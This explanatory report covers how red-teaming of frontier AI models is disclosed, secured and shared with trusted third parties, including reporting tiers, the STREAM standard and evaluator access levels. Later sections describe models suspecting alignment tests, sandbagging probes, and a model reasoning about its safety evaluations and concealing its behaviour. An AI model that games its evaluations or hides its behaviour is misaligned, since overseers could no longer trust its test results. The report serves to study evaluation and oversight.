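# Information security and trusted third parties in sensitive AI red-teaming

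## Red-teaming results and why some are kept from the public

Red-teaming means probing an AI model, as an adversary or a domain expert would, to find harmful abilities or weak safeguards. The developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, do much of it themselves. They also use outside experts, specialist companies and government bodies, partly because the work requires knowledge of subjects such as virology or nuclear weapons, and partly because people have limited trust in a company's assurances about its own product. These outsiders see things that could do damage if they spread, such as a model with its safeguards switched off. Developers and testers therefore work under confidentiality terms and security controls, and they publish only part of what they find.

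### What the tests measure

The most sensitive part of red-teaming is the dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can give real help with large-scale harm, such as biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. A high score indicates that the model could give such help. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing language models for these capabilities, distinguishes this ability from actual harm, which also depends on the setting in which the model is used, the user's intent and any filters on the model's answers.

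The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, described its testing methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. The quickest are automated question sets, which another AI model marks against an expert's rubric. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model has to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. Domain experts also question models at length, either working through a fixed scenario step by step or pursuing a broad goal to see how far the model will take them. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The automated tests take days and cover many topics, while full expert sessions and uplift studies can take several weeks. These longer tests also produce the most sensitive records, because a specialist who succeeds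 has a transcript of the model giving dangerous help.

Safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help) make it harder to test what a model knows. When a model refuses a question, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but very little about the model's knowledge. Testers need to measure that knowledge because safeguards can fail. For example, a user may "jailbreak" the model by wording requests so that it ignores its safety training. Developers therefore give some testers a reduced-safeguard model, which has some or all of the safeguards removed. UK AISI lists access to both this version and the one intended for release among the conditions for a good evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* on a later cyber test explains that the institute may turn off developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner".

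UK AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for practice attacks, called Zero Energy, which represents an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started on a machine with a network connection but no login, and had to take over the research division's Windows systems by recovering the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. The builders had not planted a way in. In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two Astra models, made by OpenAI, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Eight months earlier, the notable result had been that a model could get through a small, weakly defended network.

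The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the score does not describe the versions that the public uses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. It puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments, the kind of action a published warning is meant to prompt. But an attacker can learn from the same publication that a general-purpose model without its safeguards can do this kind of work for less than $200.

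### The model, the test material and the findings

A leak of the model itself has the widest reach, because it can harm members of the public who have never used the product. Whoever obtains a reduced-safeguard version gets help that the public version would refuse, and the developer cannot patch or recall the copy. A rival could also take over years of the developer's research. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI, names states and competitors as the most likely thieves. Criminals have also shown interest in models without safeguards. The same study describes WormGPT, a tool for phishing and writing malware whose maker said he had retrained a freely available model on malicious data. UK AISI notes that an evaluator's work may itself produce a system riskier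 than the one the developer handed over, and that new system then needs its own protection.

Test material means the questions, the marking schemes and the threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker could use a model's help to cause actual harm. A detailed threat model can be useful to an attacker on its own, so here too a leak could hurt the public. A leak also ruins the test. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model can answer from memory, and *FUSE* argues that nobody can treat a score as a measure of capability without knowing where the questions came from and whether the model has seen them before. A developer that knew the questions could also train towards them. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. This sort of leak harms the evaluators, whose expert-written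 questions become worthless, and any government or customer that keeps trusting the scores.

Red-teaming findings range from a single risk rating to the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Attackers can use such prompts immediately against a model that is already on sale, until the developer fixes the flaw. Less detailed findings can also do harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises against drawing undue attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards, because people with bad intentions could use such a ranking to choose a model. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data and results among the least risky things to give an outside tester overall, but they rate the risk of accidental exposure as high. They call their ratings indicative, and they had few public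 incidents to draw on.

### Where the idea of hazardous information comes from

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave that name to the risk that spreading true information causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea. The idea of using a fission reaction in a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible.

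Bostrom also described the attention hazard, the risk that publicity points malicious people towards an idea they would otherwise have missed, even if it is already in print. There are many ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a long search for the most effective one, and defenders who discuss their worst weaknesses in public shorten that search. Red-teaming results are a clear example of this hazard because red-teaming is a systematic search for the worst weaknesses.

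The historical evidence is suggestive. Gregory Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme, and that Japan took up biological weapons because their public repudiation in the Geneva protocols suggested that Western powers thought them useful. The paper covers both cases in one sentence and relies on earlier histories, so they show that the mechanism is real but not how often it operates. Bostrom catalogued harms but left open how common or serious they are.

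How much a disclosure matters depends on who the likely adversaries are. Lewis and colleagues reason that a few sophisticated adversaries probably already know an easily discovered fact or will soon find it, so sharing it mostly helps defenders. When the likely adversaries are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never make even an easy discovery on their own. This second situation, which uplift studies with novices examine, strengthens the case for caution about findings that would look trivial to an expert.

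Trying to conceal a result can draw attention to it. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. The rather dull memoir *Spycatcher*, for example, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that a loud dispute over whether to release a result advertises it. These are reasons to decide who will see what before testing starts.

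### Anthropic's biology tests of 2023

*Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, published in 2023 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an early public account of such testing. It reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model. They began with threat models that set out which information is dangerous, how the pieces combine, and how accurate and how frequent the model's correct answers would have to be. Because causing harm often takes a chain of correct answers, a single alarming one counted for little. The experts learned to jailbreak the model and worked through a purpose-built secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of the public version. The project also produced quantitative tests of what the model could do.

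Anthropic called the details highly sensitive and published only the general lessons. The model sometimes gave expert-level answers, though infrequently in most areas studied, and larger models did better. The company judged that models without mitigations could help a malicious person more than the internet alone could. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but growing, and that the risk could become real within two to three years. Changes to training reduced the harmful answers, and filters made it harder to collect several pieces of dangerous information in a row.

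The account also described institutional needs that have since shaped the field. Anthropic wrote that the work required "partnerships with trusted third parties and strong information security protections", because expert-written tests would themselves contain sensitive information. It wanted new, impartial organisations to run national security evaluations and stand between the companies, governments and other interested parties. Readers had to trust a company with a product to sell about the underlying findings, because the post contained no scores or transcripts.

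The 2023 account no longer describes what models can do. Anthropic later ran controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. In March 2025, *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that Anthropic's newest model gave novices some uplift in a small study, but that even the best plan written with the model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Scores have kept rising, and SecureBio, which writes and runs biology tests, has since reported that frontier models outperform its human-expert baselines.

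### Who the third parties are

A trusted third party is an outside body that is allowed to see a sensitive model, test or finding because of its expertise, legal commitments and security. Many are third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test another developer's model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. SecureBio covers biology and publishes scores for nine companies' models.

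UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. National laboratories, state-owned research centres some of which design nuclear weapons, contribute classified knowledge that private evaluators cannot lawfully hold. The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit funded by its members Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Rival developers can use it to agree on guidance and share sensitive material.

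Evaluators' access ranges from permission to query a model to full access to its internals, and specialists divide this range into access levels. Evaluators supplement the developer's own testing. According to a Frontier Model Forum report on outside assessments, they can help confirm that a company's internal methods measure the risk effectively. They do not certify that a model is safe, and UK AISI considered the science too immature for that when it described its methods.

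### What secrecy costs

Withholding data about a danger can slow work on countermeasures and delay checks on how large the danger is, as happened in biology in 2013. Researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin, which they said existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. Lewis and colleagues write that this severely restricted the number of groups able to work on a treatment. It also delayed scrutiny until other laboratories obtained the organism, and their results contradicted the original claims about how unusual the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked.

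UK AISI says that it cannot release all its AI testing results because they often contain sensitive material. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that fuller disclosure would raise public trust and let other researchers replicate and compare studies, but that it might also increase the risks being studied. It therefore sorts information into reporting tiers according to who may receive it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined what developers publish about their biology tests and concluded that usually only benchmarks, meaning standard question sets, come with enough information to interpret the result. Outsiders cannot tell what the reported performance corresponds to in expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which come closest to a real threat. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, even evaluators and governments may soon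 struggle to verify rigorous claims that a model will stay under control.

Secrecy also keeps warnings from people who could use them. A hospital or software maintainer cannot prepare for a model's ability if only the developer and a few officials know about it, and other developers cannot look for the same flaw in their own models.

The companies have accepted in principle that some outsiders must see information the public cannot. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes the promise that leading developers made in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. They promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or divulge commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They also promised to give more detailed information to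 trusted actors, including their home governments. Because the exception covers both danger to the public and harm to the company's business, someone who reads only the published part cannot tell which was the reason for withholding the rest.

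## Deciding which findings go to whom

The Seoul commitments left each company to judge which details were too risky to publish. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a more specific approach for biology tests. Instead of releasing or withholding a whole study, a company would sort its parts into three reporting tiers. The Forum developed the tiers through discussions with experts and its member companies, and calls them preliminary. The members had a stake in the outcome because the tiers apply to their own results.

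### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The public tier holds what a research paper could safely contain. A public report would give the research question, the general field (such as virology), the type of test, the participants' expertise and the models tested. It would include a sample question with any hazardous part, such as the name of a virus, blacked out. It would also state the main results, an overall risk level and the study's limitations. If the testers used a public benchmark, the Frontier Model Forum wants them to report its methods and results in full.

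The trusted-network tier is for government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers and bodies that pass material between them. Members of this tier may see complete threat models, detailed methods, a full interpretation of the results and an outline of how the testers enhanced the model. If a threat could cause very large-scale damage, the forum would keep the complete threat model mostly private even within these networks.

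The private tier is for people who must act on the information, usually the developer, the company deploying the model, the evaluator or national security officials. It covers specific vulnerabilities, private question sets and the data that testers used to make a model better at a biology test. Evaluators may sometimes lend each other question sets, and the forum's members have a separate agreement for sharing sensitive material.

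The forum advises sharing information with a wider audience only when there is high confidence that doing so will not create a hazard. A study's authors cannot always judge this before they see the results. Eight of the eighteen items in the forum's list are marked with an asterisk because their tier may depend on what the study found. One is the model's name, which should normally be public because it helps other researchers repeat the work, but not when it would point attackers to a dangerous product.

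The guidance is inconsistent about whether to name a commercially available model that has a serious flaw. The passage on naming models favours disclosure, because outside security experts could then help fix the problem. A later passage advises against publishing the name of any model whose flaw could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator who found such a flaw would have to choose which passage to follow.

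The forum suggests sharing vulnerabilities more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a preset period such as 12 months. The time limit stops a developer from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it, although the flaw may still be exploitable when the period ends. The time limit works poorly for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair the downloaded copies, so publishing their flaws after a year would help attackers as much as defenders.

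### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed about whether to publish elicitation methods, which testers use to draw out a model's full ability. These include giving the model tools, building software that breaks a task into steps for it, and training it further on chosen material. Many wanted the methods made public, because a low score means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. Others feared they would help malicious users get more out of the model. The forum found too little agreement to put the methods in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent and the general approach, such as the use of tools, and sharing the rest only within trusted networks.

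The experts also differed over what the forum calls an "inability safety claim", a claim that a model is safe because it lacks a certain ability. Some argued that such a claim calls for more openness across every category of information. If the model really lacks the ability, an account of its failures is of little use to an attacker. Outsiders also need to check the claim, because if it is wrong, a dangerous model could go on sale with weak safeguards.

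This argument applies to some details better than others. Readers need scores, sample sizes and elicitation effort to check the claim, and publishing them does little harm. But a complete threat model remains dangerous even when the tested model failed, because an attacker can try the same plan with a better model a year later.

The leading companies now make fewer claims of this sort. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from saying that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities to saying that their most powerful models might have them. Their case for safety then depends on blocking harmful answers and preventing theft of the model. Claims of inability are still useful to developers of weaker models. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) names its biology tests and reports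 that the model scored no higher than similar open models.

### One study sorted twice

Suppose a developer recruits 100 people with no laboratory training. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use a reduced-safeguard version of a new model. Over several weeks, they attempt harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous work. In a reassuring outcome, six people in each group finish. In an alarming outcome, six finish with the internet alone and 30 finish with the model. During the study, the testers also discover a prompt that gets past the safeguards of the version intended for release.

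The table applies the forum's guidance to both versions. Some placements are judgment calls, because the forum offers general recommendations and no firm rules.

| Part of the study | Reassuring result | Alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Research question and limitations | Public | Public |
| Exact field and participants' background | Public | Public, but in vaguer terms |
| Name of the model | Public | Trusted network or private while the safeguards are inadequate |
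| Completion rates | Public | Overall risk level public, figures to the trusted network |
| Sample task | Public, with hazardous words removed | Trusted network if it shows where the model helps |
| Detailed methods | Trusted network, or public if the inability argument prevails | Trusted network |
| Analysis of each step | Summary public, details to the trusted network | Trusted network or private |
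| Complete threat model | Trusted network | Private if the threat is severe |
| Prompt that defeats the safeguards | Private until a fix or a set date | Private until a fix or a set date |

Real studies have been more open than this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that detect and block harmful exchanges.

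The detailed results are less reassuring than the headline. So few people finished that the data were compatible with anything from AI greatly reducing the success rate to AI making it 2.6 times as high. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, again with wide uncertainty. A reader who saw only "no significant difference" would have missed this, which is a good reason to hold studies that claim to have found no danger to a higher standard.

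*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported an alarming result. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet, and nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The paper names the models, but all were commercial products, so it falls within the forum's exception for models that the public can already use. Both studies tested models from 2025, which today's models have surpassed.

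### What silence gives away

Several rows of the table depend on the result, so a reader who knows the rules can infer something about the result from what is missing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models (20%) cross a danger threshold. Developers withhold the details for 180 of those (90%) and, perhaps for commercial reasons, for 80 of the other 800 (10%). If a report lacks details, the probability that its model crossed the threshold rises from 20% to about 69% (180 of 260). If the report includes them, the probability falls to under 3% (20 of 740).

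These rates are illustrative, and the size of the leak depends on the gap between them. If developers withheld details for 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the others, silence would raise the probability only to about 27%. If the two rates were equal, it would stay at 20%.

The public may have good reason to know that a model has crossed a threshold, and the forum's guidance allows a developer to publish the overall risk level even then. But omissions can also reveal finer details. If a company usually names the branch of biology it tested and one report leaves it out, an attacker may guess that the model is dangerous in the missing branch.

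A developer can reduce what readers infer from withheld details by fixing the report format before testing. It chooses which headings every report will contain and which details it will always keep private, then follows that plan whatever it finds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several options for outside reviews, from complete silence to publishing only the fact that a review took place, with its purpose and dates. Such a notice reveals nothing about the result if the company always publishes only that, but readers can infer a bad result if it does so only after bad reviews. The paper also discusses a standard rating system, which could let readers compare developers.

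To be consistent, a developer must either withhold harmless details about safe models or publish some uncomfortable ones about dangerous models. Consistency also conflicts with the proposal for extra openness about claims of inability. If developers publish more when results are reassuring, readers can more easily infer a bad result when they publish less. One possible compromise is to set a generous public minimum for every study, including scores and the quality of the testing, and to keep threat models private in all of them.

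### The STREAM reporting standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer the most developed template for such a minimum, drawn up with feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM covers the chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports, the documents developers publish about a new model's testing. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test concerns, how its designers built and marked it, how the testers drew out the model's ability, how the model scored, how people or other models scored, and how the developer interpreted the results.

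For each criterion, a report earns one point for full information, half a point for meeting a stated minimum and nothing for less. McCaslin and colleagues consider the evidence sufficient for independent scrutiny only if the report fully satisfies every criterion. The points measure how well a developer describes its tests, so an honest description of a poor test can still score well, and a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

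STREAM asks developers to report which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they set those thresholds before testing. In one example answer, a fictional developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill, because human novices reach 60%. A higher score would call for further tests. Registering the threshold in advance prevents the developer from moving it after an awkward result. STREAM also asks developers to report what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether its members disagreed.

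Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. STREAM asks for much more information about elicitation than the Frontier Model Forum does, including sample prompts and limits on computing time where possible. However, it lets developers share methods for defeating safeguards privately with a third party instead of publishing them.

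The common headings make omissions easier to notice, and a third party's statement gives some assurance about what was left out. Some information can still leak, because a developer can decide what to redact after seeing the results. A stricter version would require the third party's statement in every report, even if nothing was redacted, and an auditor could check the redactions.

STREAM's full requirements do not cover uplift studies or expert red-teaming, which usually produce more sensitive evidence. Its advice for uplift studies is only preliminary. It recommends that researchers explain how they chose the tasks and recruited participants, what AI training the participants received, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

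### RAND's review before and after the research

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a procedure for deciding whether to publish its own biosecurity findings. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a review that begins before a project has funding. The lead researcher fills in a ten-question form about the information the work might produce, who could misuse it and what good it could do. If the project has no apparent hazard, the researcher can stop after the first question. If the project is approved, a second form of 16 questions is due within eight weeks of the start, or by the midpoint if that comes sooner. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication, to catch anything unexpected.

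Some of the answers are scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how bad the consequences would be. The reviewers average the scores and place the project on a five-by-five grid, which has four possible outcomes:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous methods or data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with people who need them |
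| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, falls into the intermediate group. Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid alone, because it puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same band even though the expected harm from the second is a hundred times greater. For unlikely but catastrophic events, they recommend calculating the expected harm directly.

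The forum's tiers have no equivalent to RAND's last outcome because they cover only who should receive each part of a study that is going ahead. An AI developer could use the two together, with a review of the whole project before testing and the tiers to sort its contents afterwards. The early review would also help with the problem of silence, since people cannot let a result they do not yet know influence what they plan to publish. The results can still influence RAND's final review, but its decisions can be compared with the earlier plan.

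The procedure depends on self-regulation. In difficult cases, RAND's leaders may consult a review board that includes outside experts, but the board only advises and RAND makes the decision. One expert consulted for the project cautioned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when recipients are supposed to share it only with those who need it. The forum's trusted networks have the same problem.

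### How little readers can infer from published tests

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had helped write the standard, and the reports predate it. The companies had a chance to comment on the assessments. Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison were not even partly met by any of the reports. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete account of what would have changed the conclusion.

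An omitted detail can change what a score appears to mean. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a dangerous field that the easier version had hidden. Google's report left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests.

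Epoch AI examined eight companies' biology tests in 2025. It found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so readers could not tell whether the companies had withheld results or never run the tests. Public benchmarks were also of limited help because models already scored close to the maximum on most of them. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of the difficulty of real laboratory work.

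Readers knew even less about the other tests. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the danger threshold for its bioweapon-planning trial as a multiple of the score people achieved with the internet alone, 25%. Five times that baseline would be 125%, but Anthropic did not explain whether a score could exceed 100% or publish the marking scheme. Epoch AI concluded that readers mostly had to trust the companies' reported results, even though companies have an incentive to test too little or play down what they find. It still thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections, because the available evidence could not rule out the danger.

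Developers can reply that the marking scheme for a weapons plan lists what a successful plan needs, and that they cannot take it back after publication. Governments and trusted experts, who are most able to act on it, can read it privately. Atanda and colleagues point to al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which Ayman al-Zawahiri began after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory using the open literature, though it never carried out its plans. The case shows that terrorists do read scientific papers, which supports keeping marking schemes and threat models private.

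Epoch AI accepts that some secrecy is valid but doubts that safety explains why a company would omit the range of possible scores or who did the red-teaming. Fear of legal liability may be another reason. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants supported tiered disclosure but also warned that, without liability protections, companies have strong reasons to suppress information about risks.

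Evaluators can publish a good deal without revealing the hazardous parts. In April 2026, SecureBio had a week's access to unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off. Its public report includes the dates, the scores, the refusal rates and the roughly 22 hours that three experts spent questioning the models. It also quotes a response in which a model refused a task but then named suitable tools for it, with general labels in place of the task and the tools. SecureBio disclosed that rewording a request could weaken the models' refusals, and that it had not systematically tested the safeguards against determined users. Under a strict reading of the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, it might have kept the finding about rewording private until OpenAI had fixed the weakness. The general description let readers know that the refusals were unreliable without giving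 them a prompt to copy.

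## What outside testers are given and what they agree to

Developers can limit what an evaluator such as SecureBio discovers through the access they grant, and what it publishes through an agreement signed before testing. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI prepared to release it, then described what it had received and what OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing. Few engagements are so well documented, and other accounts from OpenAI and METR describe the earlier stages.

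### Choosing an evaluator

The developer decides whether to involve an outsider, whom to ask and what to ask for. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the purposes this work can serve. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider checks the developer's own tests by rerunning them or by reviewing their design and the reasoning from the results to a claim of safety. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies its own methods, which may include attacks on the safeguards. Developers also bring in outsiders for expertise they lack.

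What an outside evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Repeating a test requires an almost identical version of the model, the original prompts and the marking scheme, while reviewing a company's reasoning may require only documents. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review of the second kind for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained the model further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to spend several weeks examining its methods and results. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for not adopting the rest of their recommendations.

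Developers have few outside evaluators to choose from, and the forum expects evaluators to show they can protect sensitive access before they receive it. The forum lets the developer decide when outside testing happens and how deep it goes. It also suggests that confirming the developer's own tests may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. But those tests are often the main evidence of how far the model is from that threshold, so a flaw in them could also lead the developer to ask for too little outside scrutiny.

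### Signing the non-disclosure agreement

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one excerpt, confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models output and any work the evaluator produces with them. The evaluator may publish research based on its work only if the use is non-commercial, the text reveals nothing confidential without written permission, and OpenAI approves it in writing. Another excerpt makes the contract terms confidential too, so an evaluator bound by it would need permission to disclose them.

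The clause defines an unreleased model as any version that the public cannot use on the proposed publication date, so it no longer makes results from a version confidential once that version is released to the public. Versions with reduced safeguards are never released to the public, so their outputs stay confidential, although they are often the best evidence of what the model can do. Another, more generous excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish results from the public version of a product without approval.

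METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that it uses to keep its side of such agreements. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. METR warns them that even confirming that it lacks access to something can give information away, as can betting on a public prediction market. They must also avoid sweeping remarks, such as claiming that no company has anything close to a certain capability. These rules protect the developers, but they also prevent some of the best-informed people outside the companies from correcting public misunderstandings about what unreleased models can do.

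### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen material). White-box access lets the tester examine and alter the model's internal states. These terms describe only how far the tester can see inside the model, so a black-box tester may still receive a version with reduced safeguards.

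Companies can give outside testers information about a model's training data, deployment, internal tests and safeguards. For example, a tester who has read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can better judge whether the model failed to answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it was following an instruction. Some companies offer assurances in place of documents. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but an evaluator cannot check it without seeing those results.

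Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, chain of thought, reduced-safeguard versions, filters switched on or off | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities it assigns to them, and the filters' responses | Adds full access to internal states and filters, and custom training methods |
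| Information | Outline of training topics, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, description of safeguards | Adds deployment settings and detailed test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What it can detect | Obvious weaknesses and abilities that prompting brings out | Hidden abilities that further training brings out, and more precise estimates of behaviour | Harmful behaviour that prompting misses, including deliberate underperformance |
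| What it exposes | Dangerous answers and working jailbreaks | Clues to the model's size and design, and material for defeating its safeguards | Possibly the model's parameters, and trade secrets about its training |

The levels do not always match their descriptions. Charnock and colleagues call the information in AL1 minimal, but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which they class elsewhere as substantial disclosure. They also say AL1 testers have too little time to design their own tests, even though AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days. Developers can choose different levels for different dimensions, so an evaluation report is more informative if it lists exactly what the tester received than if it gives only a level.

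### What each level can reveal

Testers who can read a model's chain of thought can find problems that its answers don't show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might cause the company to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggested that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have had no reason to wonder whether the model was behaving well because it suspected a test.

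Even with the chain of thought, black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer each time it is asked a question. A tester who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 attempts. With AL2 access, the tester can instead calculate the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of it. This works only for wording the tester specifies in advance. A dangerous answer can take many forms, so the tester still has to sample.

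Fine-tuning gives AL2 testers another way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities, because it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. But it also leaves the tester with training material and methods for getting past the safeguards, which an attacker could steal and use. Sharing the model's word probabilities is also a risk, because a skilled analyst can use them to work out details of its size and architecture.

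AL3 testers can look for signs of deception inside the model and can disturb its internal states to see whether hidden behaviour appears. This may be the best way to catch a model that has learned to behave well when it suspects it is being tested. But most of the evidence comes from open models. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

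### What evaluators received in practice

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though elsewhere in the paper they give the period as one week. Either figure is about a quarter of the 20 business days in AL1. SecureBio also had one week with GPT-5.5. In a week or less, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they usually cannot build new ones or repeat those that fail.

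METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model in Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to an earlier risk questionnaire. This access resembles AL1 on the model dimension, since the list includes no fine-tuning, word probabilities or internal states. Apollo Research and UK AISI also evaluated the model. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that all three evaluators found evidence of the model reasoning about the tests and concealing its behaviour.

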